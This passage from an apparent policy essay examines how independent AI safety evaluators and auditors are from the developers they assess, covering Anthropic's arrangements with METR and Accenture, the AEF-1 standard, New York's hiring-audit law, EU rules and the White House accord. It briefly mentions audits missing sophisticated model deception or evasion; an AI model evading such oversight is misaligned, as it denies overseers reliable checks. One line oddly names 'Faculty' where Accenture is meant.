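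Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said funding should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed yet. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture, with its own teams and marketing, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff.

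Four weeks after the deal, Anthropic said that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, it named Accenture as one of its evaluators.

Anthropic would account for very little of Accenture's revenue. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, which the announcement does not imply, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could probably argue that it can afford to lose Anthropic as a client, and that it would suffer if its many other clients stopped believing its reports. But the managers who handle the account may depend on it much more than the company does. Enron was also a tiny part of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and the partners who handled its account still had a great deal to lose. Accenture's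 independence therefore also depends on how much of Faculty's income, and of its managers' bonuses, comes from Anthropic.

The commercial partnership is a bigger problem than the fee. The SEC's rules let an accounting firm buy an audit client's products as an ordinary customer, so they might allow Accenture's use of Claude Code. But they forbid most other direct business relationships with an audit client, and a joint group that markets services based on Claude would almost certainly be one. If Accenture found Claude dangerous, the finding would damage a product it trains its own staff to sell.

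As a customer, Accenture does have some reason to look for faults, because its own programmers rely on the product. ISO/IEC calls a check by a purchaser a second-party check. Such checks can be strict, but a purchaser cares most about faults that would affect its own business. Accenture has good reason to care whether Claude leaks a client's data, but no special reason to care whether someone else can use Claude to build a weapon.

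Anthropic's payment probably matters most in the alignment assessments, where the evaluators must decide which odd behaviours are worth worrying about. As with the forensic experts, work that requires more judgment is easier for a client to influence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November 2026. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

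If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, then Goodfire has an investor that competes with OpenAI, the company it is assessing. That might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, which would be unfair. It might also make OpenAI reluctant to show Goodfire its most valuable secrets, which could lead Goodfire to miss problems. A small investment probably has little effect of either kind. Still, an evaluator can be independent of the company it assesses and have ties to that company's rival.

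The table below compares Anthropic's two arrangements with the position of an ordinary employee.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Employee of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the evaluator? | METR | Accenture | The developer |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic | The developer |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The developer |
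| Who can redact? | Anthropic, and METR can disclose that it has done so | No standards when the companies announced the deal | The developer, which can also withhold the whole report |
| Who can end it? | Either side | Either side, as their contract allows | The developer |

On employment and pay, METR is in a much stronger position than an employee. On access, all three depend on the developer.

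### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR has published completed checklists with its reports.

AEF-1's central condition for independence is that the developer, which it calls the system provider, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This is close to ISO/IEC's definition of independence as freedom from another organisation's control. An employee of the developer clearly fails AEF-1's condition. METR appears to meet it, while whether Accenture does depends on how far its contract lets Anthropic direct the work.

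AEF-1 handles most lesser ties by requiring the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. The checklist covers, for example, whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. The evaluator must also disclose any ownership stake held by a competitor of the developer, so Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds one.

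Relying on disclosure makes sense in a small field, where a strict ban on conflicts of interest might leave nobody qualified to do the work. Even so, readers who learn of a conflict have to guess how much to discount the findings. Accounting codes require disclosure of some ties, but they also forbid many outright.

### Gaps in the standard

In an article on 28 November, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between organisations. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to its standard, AEF-1. After reading it, he argued in a second article on 3 December that it was full of loopholes.

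The checklist's clearest loophole is that it covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it, or is about to join it. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier years too. *PNAS*, for instance, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks anyway, and readers know about them only because it did. A less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist truthfully without mentioning the talks.

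The international accounting code requires members of an audit team to tell their firm when they begin negotiating a job with the client. The firm can then take them off the audit or have someone else review their important judgments. The same rule would have been sensible here, particularly because the prospective employer was about to go public and could offer valuable shares.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but not by its competitors. By contrast, two American heart associations treat ties to rival manufacturers as relevant when a panel writes medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could similarly let a colleague with a conflict of interest gather data but have no say in the conclusions.

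Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with a hypothetical family. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with shares to replace the ones he gave up. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

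The example is deliberately absurd, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts would presumably cover some of it. But a general duty lets the person with the conflict decide whether to disclose it, and that person is badly placed to judge. Specific questions about siblings, donors' investments and recent jobs would take evaluators perhaps an hour to answer.

Some other ties would be much harder to remove. Bak-Coleman notes that when METR published a report evaluating OpenAI and other companies, one METR researcher had recently left OpenAI. Few people know how to assess the most advanced models, and many of them learned how at the companies that build those models. Evaluators that couldn't hire anyone with this background would find fewer faults. They would keep most of this expertise if they only barred former employees from evaluating their old company for a year or two, as audit firms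 do in some cases.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Amodei proposed embedding evaluators "such as METR" in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Soon afterward, in September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not really independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

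For the first, Gyges relied mainly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspected that METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules.

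The November assessment weakens this objection but does not answer it. METR contradicted Anthropic on matters that Anthropic cared about, so its social ties evidently do not make it a mouthpiece. But independence in appearance is a separate requirement, and a reasonable observer who knew about the shared building and the job talks might still doubt METR's independence. Many readers will not know about these ties. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed METR's estimate to "an independent monitoring group".

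The objection about staffing still seems right. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's work, on a single question about a company whose research changes from month to month. That produced a useful estimate, but it would not be enough to check every safeguard or notice a platform that everyone at the company had forgotten. Six people with continuing access could cover more, but still only a small part of the whole.

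Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. METR cannot order Anthropic to correct a report or delay a model. Financial auditors usually cannot give such orders either, but a listed company needs its auditor's approval, whereas an AI developer that dislikes METR's opinion can stop asking for it.

Gyges also argued that the proposal was so inadequate that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. That is harder to accept after November, because a company that only wanted to evade oversight would have been unwise to show METR a private report less reassuring than the public one.

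The organisations have responded to these doubts mostly by describing their policies. METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest. It believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Anthropic maintains that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety, and that they make this responsibility easier to verify. These replies address money and accountability, but METR still relies on Anthropic for access.

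### Accounting's five threats

The accounting code's five threats to independence help separate serious problems from minor ones. The two evaluators inside Anthropic differ most clearly on self-interest. Accenture's comes from the fee and the sales partnership and affects the whole company, while METR's comes from the tokens and from individual employees who might like to work at Anthropic. METR could remove much of this last conflict by taking people off an assessment when they start job talks.

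Self-review is a subtler issue. METR helped devise the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measurements of what their models can do, and many developers have since based their safety policies on it. When METR examines whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in such a policy, it is working within a framework it has reason to think well of. It might find breaches but be slow to conclude that the framework itself is the wrong one. An evaluator from another field, such as aviation safety, might ask different questions.

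The same threat can arise during a review, because an evaluator whose comments have shaped a text may be inclined to approve the next version. Anthropic planned to revise the February risk report after METR criticised it. METR (2026) handled this well by publishing both its original review and the updated one, with an account of the differences, so readers can see what it thought before the changes.

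The advocacy threat applies mainly to Accenture, which assesses Claude's safety while promoting it to customers through the joint business group. METR has no product to sell, but its staff and donors may have strong views about the dangers of AI, which could bias it towards alarm.

Embedding makes familiarity a bigger problem for any evaluator, because people who share an office tend to become friends. Returning factory inspectors saw the managers only occasionally, whereas an embedded evaluator may see the same engineers every day. The experimental evidence on acquaintance is mixed, but replacing some of the team every year or two would be an easy precaution and would also bring in people with different assumptions.

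METR's funding protects it less from intimidation than from any other threat to its independence. Anthropic has not publicly threatened METR, but it doesn't need to, because both organisations know that Anthropic decides whether METR comes back.

### Why deep access creates dependence

An evaluator without access is likely to miss faults, but one with access may withhold findings for fear of losing it. Suppose that embedding an evaluator raises the share of faults found from 20 to 70 percent, but that this fear lowers the share of found faults that are reported from 95 to 70 percent. The formula for a clean report then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.96, up from 1.23 for the outsider with little access in the earlier example.

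On these illustrative numbers, the benefit of access easily outweighs the dependence it creates. The embedded evaluator would have to suppress nearly three quarters of the faults it found before its clean report became weaker evidence than the distant outsider's. But a clean report from an outsider with moderate access, who finds half of the faults, is better evidence if the embedded evaluator suppresses more than about 32 percent of what it finds.

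Even an evaluator that cares only about public safety can have reason to withhold criticism. Suppose it expects that continued access will let it discover ten faults over the next five years that nobody else would find, and it is considering whether to criticise the wording of one of the developer's claims. If the criticism adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the developer ends the arrangement, it reduces the number of faults the evaluator can expect to find by 0.5. An evaluator that thinks the wording matters less than that will leave the criticism out, believing that this is better for public safety.

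The same evaluator would publish a serious fault without hesitation, because the fault matters more than the access. The pressure therefore falls mostly on small or debatable criticisms, such as whether to write "roughly two" or "less than two". Readers are unlikely to notice any single omission, but over several years the omissions could make a developer look much more careful than it is. Bak-Coleman's article lists future access among the things AEF-1 cannot address, and no disclosure form could capture it well, because the developer never has to mention it.

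Developers also risk their reputations if they retaliate against an evaluator. Anthropic has publicly committed itself to embedded evaluation and has signed a White House accord on working with outside auditors or evaluators. If it expelled METR the week after a critical report, many people would assume the report was the reason. This risk protects METR against open retaliation, but less so against kinds that outsiders would find hard to detect, such as slower answers, fewer interviews or a narrower choice of topics next time.

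Some remedies don't require a new law. A developer could promise an evaluator access for a fixed period, say two years, regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators could report every request for information that the developer refused or delayed, as METR already does for important redactions. Several evaluators would also help, because a developer would find it harder to explain why all of them had lost access. They would need to use different methods, and at least some should take no money from the developer.

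Access is still no substitute for good work. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially useful when an evaluator's independence is in doubt. If a second team can run the same test and get the same result, the first team's ties to the developer matter less. Other teams cannot repeat an analysis that relies on the evidence Anthropic redacted in November, because they are not allowed to see it.

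## Laws and funding arrangements that separate AI auditors from developers

METR can examine Anthropic's research only while Anthropic allows it. A law could remove that dependence by making audits compulsory and stating who may perform them. New York City has had such a law for hiring software since 2023, long enough for researchers to study how it works in practice.

### New York City's test for an independent auditor

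New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use automated tools to score or select job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law was the first to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. A program that ranks applications is much simpler than a frontier AI model, but employers that use one have the same reason as AI developers to prefer a flattering report.

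The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one capable of "objective and impartial judgment on all issues" in the audit, which closely follows the SEC's wording for accountants. An auditor fails the test in any of these cases:

- The auditor has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool.
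- At any point during the audit, the auditor has an employment relationship with the employer or with the tool's vendor.
- During the audit, the auditor has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company.

The second draft of New York City's rules for auditing hiring software spelled out that auditors cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reports that one hiring platform responded by asking the city to accept an internal team instead of an independent auditor. The city refused, so employers and vendors cannot use their own staff for the audit.

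The city's rule is looser than accounting rules in other ways. An engineer who had worked on the vendor's other products could resign and start auditing the tool a few days later, whereas an accountant who left a client would have to wait longer before auditing it. The rule also sets no general limit on auditors selling other services to the client, and it leaves the employer or vendor to choose and pay the auditor.

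### What researchers found in New York

Auditors under Local Law 144 mainly calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect on the group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using the tool whatever the result.

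For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. Applicants who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law does not apply, or is hiding a bad result.

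Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Finding the audits took the researchers hundreds of hours because the city had no public collection of them and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

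Many of the audits also lacked information about applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 10 of 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. Leaving out those 40, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 55 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

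Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked on these audits in the second half of 2023 and found problems with independence. Some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department would count as independent. The final rule forbids this. Many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and several also sold those clients advice on responsible AI, which two of them considered more lucrative than the audits. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results".

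Access to data was as much of a problem as motive. Vendors often held the data and were reluctant to release it, and the law did not require them to. Some clients supplied little data until the first results looked bad. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized, among other things, poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

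New York's definition of an independent auditor is reasonably good, at least on employment. But employers still decided whether an audit was needed, and they or their vendors controlled much of the data. A similar law for frontier AI would fail in the same way if developers decided which models and internal systems it covered.

### European rules

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers duties such as assessing and reducing the risks a service creates. The article applies to an AI developer only if the developer also runs such a service, but its rules on auditors are stricter than New York's.

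| Question | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employee of the audited company do the audit? | No | No, the auditor must be an organisation independent of the platform |
| May the auditor sell the client other services? | Yes, unless they involve the tool itself | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
| How long may the same auditor serve? | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
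| May the fee depend on the result? | No specific ban | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer or vendor | The platform |

A consulting firm that helped a platform write its risk assessment in March could not audit that assessment in the autumn. A firm that did audit the platform would have to turn down related consulting work for a year afterwards, so it could not expect such work as an immediate reward for a lenient audit.

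Article 37 also gives auditors a right to see relevant data, visit the platform's premises and get answers to their questions. The platform may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt measures in response to the recommendations or explain why it will not. An evaluator inside an AI company has these rights only if the evaluator's contract provides them.

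The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps AI developers show they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks. They may skip this if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed.

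The exception for failed searches is understandable while few evaluators exist, but it means evaluations will be missing where evaluators are scarcest. The code also lets the developer choose the evaluator. It calls for tests of models, which an evaluator could complete without checking whether the company's safeguards cover every way of accessing the model.

### California and New York State

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

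SB 53 may do more for insiders than for outside auditors. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and from retaliating against employees who assess safety risks and report a serious danger. These provisions should make employees more likely to report the faults they find, but do not make those employees independent of the developer.

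New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Neither state requires an independent audit of a developer's safety claims, so neither has had to define who could perform one.

### The White House accord

The US government has asked for outside auditors without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord. It describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

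- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from both the internal and external auditors.

The accord requires both an internal check and a separate, independent one, much as large companies have both internal and external audits. A company cannot meet the second requirement by calling its own safety team the external auditor.

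But the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent external auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but Desai is right about the gap. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or one that markets the developer's models, as Accenture does for Anthropic.

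In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted a White House statement that they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a plan for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by that date. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

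Somewhat oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. The companies write those standards themselves, so an auditor could honestly confirm that a company meets a standard that is too weak. Early hiring could help if the auditors used that month to criticise the drafts, though they would then be reviewing standards they had helped to shape.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

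### Anthropic's proposals for federal law

Dario Amodei went further than the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. If Congress passed it, evaluators' access would no longer be voluntary, so a company could not withdraw it after a critical report.

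The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker on evaluators' qualifications. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence. A regulator can revoke the licence of an evaluator that hides faults, although having a licence does not make an evaluator independent. Without licences, the law would need some other penalty for hiding faults.

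### Independence that rises with the level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for AI audits. They conclude that internal audit functions alone are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Several members of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from more demand for audits, though many of the proposals would also restrict them.

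The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels have stricter independence requirements.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the audit can miss | Independence required | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system for a few weeks, with limited non-public information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
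| AAL-2 | Systems and company practices for months, with internal documents and interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, and long-running concealment | Cooling-off periods, income from several sources, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Any system or decision, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
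| AAL-4 | All relevant systems continuously, including the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several independently selected teams | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit of Claude would probably have missed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms, because at that level the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 audit would have found the missing filters only if it had sampled those platforms. At AAL-3, every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, so the auditor is less likely to miss a platform the company forgot.

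In January 2026, the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

It recommends other safeguards. A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. Audit firms should keep auditing apart from consulting, and public registers should list conflicts of interest. Developers may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should document their responses. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. The last rule would be particularly useful, because hiding evidence would count against the developer even when nobody can force it to reveal that evidence.

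The weak point is that a developer may pay its auditor directly at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels the paper considers realistic in the near term. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. The accord's signatories have to hire auditors by the same deadline, and the accord does not stop each company from choosing and paying its own.

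### Who could appoint and pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence about which would work. The main proposals differ in who appoints the auditor and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor still has to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies together | More work from a fund that needs their contributions |
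| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or other outside body | The developer at a fixed rate, or a fund | More assignments from that body |
| Licensed verifier | The developer | The developer | The client's next contract |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | More work from an insurer that wants to limit its own losses |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Approval from political superiors |

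### A pooled industry fund

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars and many other products. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar form of pooled inspection for AI.

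Each leading company would contribute, for instance, 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the proposal's estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

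The $10 million looks sufficient. At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would pay for about ten basic AAL-2 audits, or at least a year of more demanding work. Cost is a poor reason for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing to skip an independent audit.

A voluntary fund depends on its contributors, though. If its assessors embarrassed a large company, that company could withdraw its money, and the remaining contributors might press for gentler assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the founders and provide the initial money, but the Forum represents the companies that the assessors would examine. A compulsory levy would solve much of this problem, as it does for the board that inspects US audit firms. The assessors would also need guaranteed access to developers' internal systems, which funding alone does not provide.

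### Assignment by a third party

A regulator could assign auditors even if developers still paid them. The developer would pay a fixed fee and would not choose the auditor, so an auditor could not win the job by promising to be lenient. Random assignment was part of the successful reform in Gujarat, although nobody tested it there on its own.

Assigning auditors would be harder for AI because the work is specialised. Any competent laboratory can sample a factory's wastewater, but very few organisations can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If only three could do it, a developer would have a good idea of who was coming and could cultivate all three. Some might also have to decline because their staff had recently worked for the developer.

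Developers could also fairly object that they would have to show valuable secrets to an organisation they had not chosen and might not trust to protect them. The regulator could set security requirements for every auditor in the pool and let a developer reject an auditor for a documented conflict of interest, such as an investment by a competitor. It should not accept a general complaint that the auditor is unsuitable, because a developer could use that to reject any strict auditor.

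Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms for access, independence and reporting, to discourage developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. These terms would still help if auditors were assigned, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor could otherwise try to weaken the audit by negotiating a narrow scope.

### Licensed verifiers chosen by developers

Several American bills would instead create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check whether developers achieve the safety outcomes it sets. The idea draws on Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets", in which companies must pay for oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation.

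AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes federal and state efforts to have verifiers check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered developers a shield from liability. Virginia is studying the model.

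The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. A verifier with high standards could lose clients to one with lower standards. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, but certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

Having few possible clients would make AI auditors more dependent on each one. If five verifiers shared five leading developers equally, each would depend on one developer for all of its AI auditing work. Even a verifier that audited all five for equal fees would get 20 percent of its AI auditing income from each, above the accounting code's 15 percent threshold for listed clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors may find such limits hard to meet, and suggest that auditors could take on other kinds of clients or that AI may need a higher threshold.

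Supporters reply that the alternative is a regulator that understands the technology less well than companies do. Legislators write rules slowly, and a rule about today's models may be useless for next year's. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. The government would still set the goals and could revoke a verifier's licence.

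This is a good argument for using private experts, but not for letting developers choose them. Competition rewards whatever the buyer wants, and a developer may want fast approval more than a thorough search for faults. The regulator could keep most of the benefits by licensing several verifiers and assigning them to developers itself. It would also have to repeat some of their work, or it might not learn that a verifier was careless until after a disaster.

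A certificate that helps a developer defend against liability claims gives the developer another reason to look for a lenient verifier. If the certificate is wrong, it may also make suing harder for victims, even though the threat of lawsuits is one of the main pressures that keep paid financial auditors honest.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that has to pay for harm caused by a model has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. It could hire its own assessors, charge developers with weak safeguards more, or refuse to cover them. If the assessors were too lenient, the insurer would lose money, whereas a verifier paid by the developer would still keep its fee.

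The developer would probably choose its insurer and could shop around for a low premium. This matters less than shopping for a lenient verifier, because an insurer that underestimates the risk puts its own capital at stake.

Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. In 1865, a boiler explosion could ruin one brewery, but not breweries across Europe. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, and argue that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it. If victims cannot make a developer pay, neither the developer nor its insurer has much to lose.

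The policy limit also limits the insurer's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $100 billion of damage. The insurer expects to lose $1 million a year, while the total expected damage is $100 million a year. If a $1 million audit halved the risk, it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it, even though the audit would reduce the total expected damage by $50 million.

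Insurers are well placed to demand audits of ordinary risks, such as a business agent that leaks customers' data. For catastrophic risks, the law would have to require the audit and set its minimum depth. It would also have to make the results available beyond the insurer, because an insurer can raise the premium after a bad report without telling the public.

### Government evaluators

Government employees do not depend on developers' fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

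That depends on whether the government has enough staff. The institute was commenting on a framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a late evaluation would have the same practical effect as a favourable one.

Government evaluators can also be less open than private ones. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to produce a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They finished on time, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Governments generally publish few reports on their evaluations, and those reports are limited, though Brundage and colleagues note that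 the UK's AI Security Institute publishes relatively often. An unpublished evaluation may help officials, but it gives customers and the public little reason to trust a developer's claim.

### Too few auditors

All of these arrangements need qualified auditors, but in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI had substantially less.

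Strict independence rules reduce this supply, because many qualified people have worked for AI companies or own their shares. The paper suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it. For example, a developer's former security engineer could explain how its access logs work, and someone with no connection to the company could decide whether the logs support its claim. The paper also recommends training academics, who have many of the necessary skills and often fewer ties to the industry.

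Legal risk may also deter auditors. An audit firm is usually much smaller than the developers it examines and could go bankrupt if a court held it liable for a large share of a disaster. It might therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which need auditors most. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow best practices. The protection should not cover negligence, since an auditor who isn't liable for careless work has less reason to be thorough.

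### Who oversees the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The body could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff, but the government would approve its standards.

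Such a body could fall under the influence of the companies, the auditors or a government. The paper's remedies include varied funding and a board with substantial representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could use the body to target foreign competitors or protect domestic companies.

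This would reduce political influence but not remove it, and sharing power among governments might make the body slow to act. Political pressure can also be hard to see. Under a system like the one proposed for CAISI, a government that wanted to be lenient with its AI companies could cut the evaluators' budget and let the deadlines pass, without ordering anyone to approve a model.
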